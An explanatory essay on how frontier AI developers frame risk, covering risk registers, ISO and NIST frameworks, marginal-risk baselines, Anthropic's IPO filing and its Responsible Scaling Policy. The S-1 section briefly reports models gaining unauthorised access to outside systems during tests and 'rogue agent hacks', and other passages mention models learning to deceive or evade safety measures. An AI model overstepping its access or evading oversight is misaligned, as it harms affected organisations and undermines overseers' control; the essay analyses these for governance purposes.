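# Risk frameworks that treat a firm's own AI development as an external trend

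## What it means to treat your own product as an outside trend

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish risk frameworks, which are written processes for identifying, assessing and responding to the dangers of those models. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Some of these frameworks, and the statements that surround them, describe AI progress as a fact about the world for which the company must prepare, although the company's own research and releases help cause it. This way of writing can be called external-trend framing.

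A company that prepares for its next model as an outside trend will ask which safeguards it needs, meaning measures that lower a system's risk while the company still builds or uses it. This framing can leave out whether to build the model and, once it exists, whether to release it, which the company can also ask if it regards the model as its own project.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provided an example in December 2025. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver typically breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work, scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected its coming models to "continue on this trajectory" and was planning as though each new one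 could reach the "High" level of hacking ability in its own framework. At that level a model can write working attacks on well-defended systems, using flaws still unknown to the software's maker, or give real help with a stealthy break-in at a company or industrial site. The preparations included training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, asking outside experts to try to defeat the defences, and giving special access to people who work on cyberdefence.

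Both points on that trajectory are OpenAI products, and so are the future ones OpenAI was planning for, since "each new model" is a model that OpenAI will decide to train. The company was also helping to raise the trajectory. It wrote that it was investing in making its models stronger at defensive security tasks and, a few lines later, that defence and attack often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. None of the preparations is a decision to delay or forgo training the next model. This does not show that OpenAI had ruled those options out, because a company would not normally put its stopping rules in a blog post about safeguards. But the forecast is strange because OpenAI could make it false through its own decisions.

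### Choices and givens

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, separates what a decision-maker chooses from what she must take as given. The philosopher Johanna Thoma does this with a table whose rows are the available actions and whose columns are states of the world, meaning conditions outside the decision-maker's control that affect how each action turns out. In Thoma's example, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat. The rows are living on the boat and staying in her home town, the columns are the boat being seaworthy or not, and each cell holds an outcome, such as life on a boat with storm damage. Theorists have commonly set out decisions this way since Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

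Where a fact goes in the table determines what the decision-maker gets to think about. If "our next model is good at hacking" is a column, the only rows left are different kinds of safeguard. If the training of that model is a row, the table looks more like this:

| | Rivals' models soon reach the same ability | Rivals' models do not |
|---|---|---|
| Do not train the model | Attackers and defenders use rivals' models | Nobody has such a model yet |
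| Train it, but do not deploy it | Attackers and defenders use rivals' models, and thieves may go after the company's copy | The remaining dangers are theft and the company's internal use |
| Train it and deploy it with safeguards | Attackers and defenders have one more model to choose from | The company is the only supplier, both to defenders and to any attacker who gets past the safeguards |

A developer chooses the data, computing power and training methods, but finds out only afterwards how well the model hacks. The ability of a model in training therefore belongs in the columns, and OpenAI's policy of assuming that each new model could reach "High" is a cautious way to handle this uncertainty. It would be a mistake to put the decision to train in the columns as well.

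### Risk from inside the system

The table also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, which is too simple. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002), an economics paper about financial crises, distinguishes exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, such as a storm or an earthquake, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. Endogenous risk appears wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

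Danielsson and Shin open with the example of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. Within moments of opening on 10 June 2000, it was swaying so violently that some pedestrians clung to the side-rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months. Every walker pushes slightly sideways with each step, at a force of about 25 newtons, and Danielsson and Shin presume that the engineers expected these pushes to cancel out in a crowd walking at random. But when a floor moves, everyone on it adjusts their stance at the same time. In their account, these adjustments pushed the bridge further, which made people adjust more, until they were walking in step. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then increased sharply when ten more joined them.

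A US and British team has since attributed the sway to walkers' efforts not to fall over, rather than to synchronised footsteps, according to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*. On either account, the people on the bridge caused the wobble, and an engineer who studied only the wind would have missed the cause.

Danielsson and Shin criticize financial risk management for treating prices the way a meteorologist treats the weather, which forecasts don't affect. They compare this approach to roulette, where no bet affects the spin, and argue that markets are closer to poker. In *Financial Risk Forecasting*, Danielsson (2025) reduces the distinction to whether an agent can affect the outcome.

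A frontier developer can affect the trend in two ways. It makes the decisions about its own models, which gives it far more direct control than any walker on the bridge had, since none of them could have stopped the sway alone. Its releases probably also influence other developers, since a rival who sees a score of 76% learns that such a score is possible and may hurry to match it. The poker comparison fits this second kind of influence well.

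Still, much AI progress is outside any one firm's control. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argues that advanced hacking ability will almost certainly become available around the world, because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source alternatives improve. Near the end, it puts this more strongly: "AI will reshape cybersecurity whether institutions are ready or not." If OpenAI had stopped work in August 2025, other companies' models would very likely have kept improving.

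That argument is better at showing that the ability will arrive than at showing when. In the same plan OpenAI described frontier hacking ability as concentrated, for the moment, in a small number of leading American labs, and urged defenders to make use of that temporary lead before malicious actors catch up. If the lead time is valuable, then the pace of those few labs matters, even if no single lab can prevent the outcome. Danielsson and Shin allow for size in a similar way. A trader who is small relative to the market has little effect on it. But the funds that followed formal portfolio insurance, a rule that dictates selling as prices fall, came to only about 3% of the market's value before the crash of 1987, and their selling helped to drive the crash. (Danielsson and Shin think this figure understates the total selling pressure, because many other traders followed similar rules informally.)

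Treating AI development as an external trend is therefore fairly accurate for what other companies will do, less accurate for the speed of the field as a whole, and least accurate for a company's own next model.

### Avoidance as an ordinary response to risk

General risk management has long had a place for not going ahead. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2018), publishes ISO 31000, a guideline on managing risk for organisations of any size or sector. It contains a list of seven possible responses to a risk:

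- avoiding it, by not starting or not continuing the activity that causes it
- taking or increasing it in order to pursue an opportunity
- removing its source
- changing its likelihood
- changing its consequences
- sharing it, for example through contracts or insurance
- retaining it by an informed decision

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests changes the likelihood of harm. Never training the model at all is avoidance, the first item on the list. ISO confirmed the guideline in 2023, and it remains current, though marked for revision.

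Under the same guideline, a company's next model would belong to its internal context, which includes an organisation's strategy, objectives and technologies. ISO places "key drivers and trends" in the external context. It adds that organisational factors can be a source of risk, and that evaluating risks can lead an organisation to reconsider its objectives.

ISO 31000 does not require anyone to choose avoidance. An organisation selects responses that suit its own objectives, and avoidance conflicts with the purpose of a company that exists to build advanced AI. If no response is sufficient, the standard advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review, rather than to stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas safety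 standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for frontier AI. Under that definition, the revenue a company loses by cancelling a model is not a risk, even though the cancellation threatens the company's objectives.

### Pausing, withholding and not building

"Stopping" can refer to several different decisions, which discussions of AI often conflate. One is a pause, a temporary stop that ends once the company has met stated conditions. The company still produces the model, but later and with more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says that under company frameworks a developer may pause deployment or further development at certain thresholds until it has sufficient safeguards in place.

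Refusing to deploy a finished model removes much of the danger but not all of it, because outsiders can still steal the model and staff can go on using it. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about those decisions than about public releases. A company can also release a model but control which users get which capabilities, which is what OpenAI meant when it wrote in its April 2026 plan, "Deployment is not binary".

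If a company decides not to build a model, there is nothing to steal, use or release. This decision also has the least direct evidence to support it, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The company has to judge from forecasts and from earlier models' results, such as successive scores of 27% and 76%. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers treat "do not release" and "stop development" as distinct outcomes of crossing a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. Others use the thresholds to trigger specific safety and security standards.

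### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Whether stopping seems worthwhile depends partly on how a company measures the risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a product or activity poses. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a virus laboratory with security so poor that its absolute risk of causing a pandemic is 1% each month.

Marginal risk is the risk that a product adds to a baseline, the situation it is compared against. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 1% chance of accidentally causing a pandemic in a given month, and that their accidents are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic that month is about 8.6% with nine laboratories and 9.6% with ten. The tenth laboratory's marginal risk is therefore about 0.9 percentage points, barely below its absolute risk of 1%, because its accidents add to those of the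 others. Marginal risk falls towards zero only where the harm would have happened anyway, for instance when a criminal could get the same help from another AI model.

The LessWrong author regards marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Williams and colleagues criticise some uses of it but consider it generally sensible, partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it for cases where AI worsens an existing problem such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is given as an amount and not only as a percentage. A 5% rise would mean far more additional deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

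The size of an increase then depends on the baseline. If OpenAI's next model after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 80% on the hacking challenges, that would have been a gain of 53 percentage points over GPT-5 but only 4 over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The same arithmetic applies to risks, though a test score is not itself a risk. If a company always compares a new model with its last one, many small increases can add up to a large one that it never records.

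Williams and colleagues describe four baselines in use or under discussion: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, groups baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers are inconsistent about which they use. It also warns that under a post-AI baseline, each model can appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, still uses a post-AI comparison. It treats the added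 risk of a release as minimal if the model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that when a baseline includes current AI systems, it is often unclear whether these include the company's own or only its competitors'. Including competitors' models is a problem because each firm can then point to the others. Including the company's own models builds the external-trend framing into the calculation more directly, because everything the company has already released becomes part of the background.

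### Four questions for any risk document

These distinctions give four questions that a reader can put to a company framework, an annual report or a law:

1. Do the authors name the firm's own work as a source of the risk?
2. Do they list not building or not deploying as possible outcomes?
3. Who can choose those outcomes, and on what evidence?
4. Against which baseline do they measure the risk?

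OpenAI's post of December 2025 does reasonably well at identifying the source of the risk. The company presents the rising scores as those of its own models, although the opening line describes capabilities as "advancing rapidly" without mentioning who is advancing them. OpenAI doesn't list not building or not deploying a model among the outcomes. The closest measure is restricted access, which governs who may use a finished model. OpenAI therefore doesn't say who could decide to stop, or what test result would lead them to. It did announce a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists, but only to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. The baseline in the post is an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also remarks that misuse may be viable "from any frontier model in the industry", but doesn't say whether it would count that in favour of releasing its own.

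## AI in company risk registers and annual reports

OpenAI's December 2025 post dealt with one danger, hacking. Large companies also keep general lists of what could go wrong for the business, and many of these lists now include AI.

### How a risk register works

Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks together. It begins with the company's objectives, such as raising revenue or running a factory without accidents. Managers then list the events that could interfere with those objectives in a risk register, typically a spreadsheet with one risk per row. They score each risk for likelihood and impact, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. A supplier's bankruptcy with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 scores 8. Each row also lists a response and the manager responsible for the risk, called its owner. Managers score the risk again with the response in place,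 and review the register every few months.

One of the most widely used guides is the 2017 framework *Enterprise Risk Management: Integrating with Strategy and Performance*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five American accounting and finance associations. The framework defines risk as the possibility that events will affect a company's strategy and business objectives. It lists five responses: accept, avoid, pursue, reduce and share. Avoiding a risk can mean dropping a product line, so the framework, like ISO 31000, allows a company to stop the activity that creates the risk. If no response is good enough, managers can also change the objective or the strategy.

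The definition of risk is a bigger obstacle. If an AI model causes $10 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with its developer, and this costs the developer $1 billion in compensation, fines and lost sales, a register that measures impact on the company's finances will record $1 billion. It will leave out the other $9 billion because preventing those people's losses is not one of the company's objectives. A company can fix this by making public safety an objective, which COSO permits. Otherwise, harm to outsiders enters the register mainly as a legal, regulatory or reputational cost.

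This gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A $1 trillion catastrophe and a $10 trillion catastrophe would both ruin a company worth $500 billion, so both get a 5 for impact. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about nuclear power. US law caps what the industry must pay after an accident, but the cap doesn't limit the harm.

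### What developers tell investors

Companies keep their risk registers private. The nearest public equivalent is the "Risk Factors" section of an annual report or share prospectus, where US securities rules require a company to describe what makes its shares a risky investment.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its annual report for 2018 that new products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges, which might hurt its brands and reduce demand. Microsoft's early warnings were about the use of AI in its products. By its report for the year to June 2024, it had widened the heading to "development and use", and it acknowledged that poor practices "by Microsoft or others" could harm individuals, customers or society. Both companies therefore present AI as something they make or sell, and both describe how the harm could affect their business through brand damage,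 lost demand or legal liability. Neither passage mentions cancelling or withholding a model.

A US company files a Form S-1 before first selling shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is dated 26 October 2026. Its risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

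Much of the risk factors section in Anthropic's S-1 is about the company's own models, and in those passages the company treats AI as something it makes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company as saying that "our models write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misbehaving models could therefore introduce flaws into the training of later ones. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

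The filing's language is less direct when the stakes are highest. Anthropic attributes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to advanced AI systems in general. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Another sentence, which Mills quotes, says that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Here the safety work is described as Anthropic's, while the capabilities seem to advance by themselves, even though Anthropic also trains the models. But Mills reports this sentence alongside an admission that Anthropic's success depends on building the best frontier models, so a careful investor could infer that Anthropic is itself advancing those capabilities.

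Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down by itself. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but regards the rest of the pacing effort as useful only if the whole industry takes part. He also finds that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company warns investors in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if this fails.

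Anthropic did disclose one interruption, a delay of more than a month in training a new model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). This may be the pause that the company had announced around the start of September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. Investors would want to know about such a delay regardless of its effect on safety, because releasing a model late also delays the revenue from it.

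OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO and had not settled on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). By late October, observers expected the offering in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry).

### How much to read into a prospectus

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that harms such as job losses and rogue agents appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. The filing even lists the company's openness about AI risk as a possible problem for the company, because its statements "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out the harms the company's products could cause everyone else. As a public benefit corporation,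 Anthropic must already balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. In Chakravorti's view, its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

His complaint describes the prospectus fairly, but a prospectus exists to warn investors, who can sue if it leaves something out. Some of the harms he says are missing, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, have no obvious connection with Anthropic's products. The length of the risk section is also weak evidence of unusual alarm, because companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

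The lack of any mention of stopping AI development is even harder to interpret. Staff at the US securities regulator tend to object when a company softens a risk factor by explaining what it is doing about the problem, so lawyers leave most responses out. A company could therefore have cancelled models for safety reasons without saying so in its risk factors. Risk factors are better evidence of how a company describes its own part in causing a risk and of what it counts as a loss.

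### Buyers and developers

A hospital group that buys all its AI from suppliers can accurately list "AI capabilities advance faster than expected" in its risk register, because it has no say in what models anyone trains. It can retrain its staff, improve its defences against hacking and negotiate better contracts. It can also avoid some of the risk by refusing to use a product, but the product will still exist.

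Kierans and colleagues write that the risks of AI "emerge during development, not just adoption", and give the example of software that assesses job candidates. An employer using it can harm applicants through biased decisions. The general-purpose model underneath may be dangerous during its own training, if it learns to deceive people or get around safety measures. The employer can remove the first danger by dropping the software, but only the developer can decide not to train the model in the first place.

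Many technology companies both develop AI and use AI developed by others. Microsoft has told its investors that the AI in its products may come from Microsoft or from others, including OpenAI. Such a company needs at least two entries in its risk register, because it can cancel its own models but can only decline to use someone else's.

### One entry, worded two ways

Here is how a developer might fill in the same row of a register under each description of the risk.

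| | "AI capabilities advance faster than expected" | "We train a more capable model" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Progress across the industry | The company's decision to start a training run |
| Owner | The head of security or strategy | The executive who approves training runs |
| Likelihood | A forecast | Largely the company's choice |
| Early signs | Rivals' releases and published test scores | The company's own plans and test results |
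| Responses that come to mind | Better defences, more safety research, closer monitoring, insurance | All of these, and also training later, training a weaker model, keeping the model in-house or not training it |

Suppose managers worry that criminals will use the technology for a major attack, and score this risk at 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 20. (All the scores here are invented.) Under the first wording, they might add safeguards that cut the likelihood to 2 and the overall score to 10. They would then probably move on to the next row, because that wording describes a trend, which nobody can cancel.

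Under the second wording, the same safeguards still give a score of 10, but the managers can now compare it with the scores for other options. Keeping the model in-house might leave a likelihood of 1, because the model could still be stolen, and a total score of 5. If the company never trains the model, it adds nothing to the risk, though criminals may still get help from a rival's model.

The better wording does not guarantee a different decision. Someone will point out that the company could lose its customers without the new model, and will add that risk to the register with a 5 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. Its score of 25 will be the highest in the register. If the company's objective is to lead the industry, not building will nearly always look like the riskiest option, even to managers who have described their own role honestly. That would change only if the company counted harm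 to the public separately from harm to itself.

Insurance helps less than the table suggests. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer can therefore only reduce, avoid or accept the risk of the worst outcomes. It is odd for one company to accept that risk when most of the losses would fall on other people.

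A developer should still keep the first entry for its rivals' models, and add the second for its own.

### A framework that asks whether to proceed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four parts: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under MANAGE 1.1, the first item in the last part, an organisation determines whether a system achieves its intended purposes and whether its "development or deployment should proceed". This covers decisions not to build a system as well as decisions not to deploy it.

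Earlier, by the end of the Map function, NIST also expects an organisation to know enough about a system's context and likely effects to make an initial go/no-go decision. This decision is scheduled, and stopping is one of its listed outcomes. If a system presents catastrophic risks, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks sufficiently. It makes executive leaders responsible for such decisions. It considers harm to people, communities and the environment as well as to the organisation, so outsiders' losses matter even if they never lead to lawsuits.

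NIST's framework therefore shows that risk management can include a decision to stop, but the framework is undemanding. It is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. No test result requires an organisation to stop, and an organisation can satisfy MANAGE 1.1 by asking whether to proceed and answering "yes" every time.

There appears to be no public count of projects that organisations have stopped at this step, and NIST does not require them to report their decisions. Cancelled projects also tend to leave little public trace. The best-known recent halts are Anthropic's pause and a two-week pause at OpenAI, both in the summer of 2026. Nolan's report attributes both to security incidents that had already happened and does not mention a scheduled review under the NIST framework. In the same report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but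 asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Kierans and colleagues want the next version of the framework to require organisations to document and explain their decisions about risk trade-offs, which would at least produce some evidence. They also argue that the present version may carry more legal weight than its voluntary status implies, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where most of an industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's owner fell short of its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo. A developer that never asked whether to proceed could face a similar comparison, since asking takes very little effort.

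## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from a duty to pause to a risk report

NIST lets each organisation decide when a risk is bad enough that it should stop. In September 2023 Anthropic tried to make that decision in advance by publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, it would have to stop training a model if it got certain test results, and could not resume until it had better safeguards. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times and dropped most of that obligation. Version 3.4 came out in July 2026. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

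### The original rule

Anthropic (2023) built the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program would be ASL-1, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

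Every level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the containment measures, mainly protection against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level. It needed the deployment measures before anyone used the model, including its own staff. If Anthropic became able to build models that it could not yet protect, it would "pause the scaling" or delay deployment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

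A model can become dangerous partway through training, so the timing of the tests mattered. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger point. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that point.

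If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine the model. If the warning was a false alarm, it would write better tests and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would consider deleting them.

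The policy imposed a duty to pause, but its stated goal was to make more dangerous models safe to use, not to prohibit their development. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) argued that a pause would give it a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because the solutions would allow it to resume scaling. It compared the approach to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

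Competitors' actions had little effect on the original rule. Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but deliberately excluded other companies' language models. It feared that including them could lead to a "race to the bottom" in which each company used the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible.

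### How the exception grew

The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably, as Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the wider exception, which appears as a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

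An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, even without a rogue state or imminent catastrophe. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. But the footnote allowed the comparison that Anthropic had refused to make in 2023. Few readers seem to have noticed, since the opening pages still described a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

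### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had achieved some of its aims. It had led the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

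Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded governments and rivals to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. The higher safety levels might also require protection that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

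In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admits in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule to prepare for a case it considered likely.

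### Plans for the company, recommendations for everyone

The new policy has a table of capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The two lists are nearly the same for models that could help someone with a basic science degree make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better, and it expects to meet its own recommendations.

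They are much further apart for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that:

- nobody, including a team with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model
- the company's own staff, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause one either
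- the model has no dangerous goals, or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself for some other reason

Anthropic's plan for itself is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, study its models' behaviour, attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses, and publish what it learns. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. The plan doesn't include stopping if that happens, and Anthropic adds that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The more detailed goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, another new document, are "not hard commitments".

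### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company has released, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each type of threat, Anthropic presents its evidence, describes its safeguards and assesses the absolute risk that remains. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on any further development or deployment.

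This is the closest thing in version 3.4 to a regular go/no-go decision. The word "whether" allows the answer "no", but Anthropic has not specified how large the benefits must be or what it would do after a "no".

The timing of the reports also suits questions about deploying models better than questions about building them. A Risk Report deals with models that people are already using, inside or outside the company. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The model already exists by then, and the policy does not require a published analysis before a large training run begins, although Anthropic says its reports will reflect its reasoning about the risks of training as well as deployment.

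Outsiders have a limited role in reviewing risk reports. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request an external review.

### Counting rivals' models

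Special rules apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it still wants to go ahead, partly because of a marginal risk analysis. A footnote defines this as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The company must then disclose four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
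- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and the Trust only receive it afterward. Anthropic doesn't define "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and therefore helps determine whether the final say stays with the officer and the chief executive.

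The word "unavoidably" in the footnote fairly describes Anthropic's own options, since Anthropic cannot cancel a rival's model. But every developer can say the same of its rivals, and a rival's next model may be partly a response to Anthropic's last one.

The rules do make it harder for Anthropic to rely on the argument without saying so. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds little marginal risk. It must also explain the benefit of advancing the frontier, which means comparing its plans with not advancing it.

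### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios involving competitors. Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must do | Is delay required? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
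| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor has poor safeguards or keeps its safeguards secret. That may well be the most common situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

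In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying that even in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, 2026). On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. A company needs no policy to pause its own work, so the sentence is useful mainly as a statement of what Anthropic intends.

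### A threshold that depends on the speed of progress

Anthropic can find that it has crossed the automated-research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It can also find this if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that is probably related to automated research.

Acceleration here means double the usual rate of progress, and Anthropic measures progress by multiplication. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the year's gain is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

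Anthropic has changed the comparison several times. Version 2.2 used a fixed historical rate, which the company roughly estimated at 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that rate meant fitting two years of progress into one, which is 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the same years as its baseline. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly.

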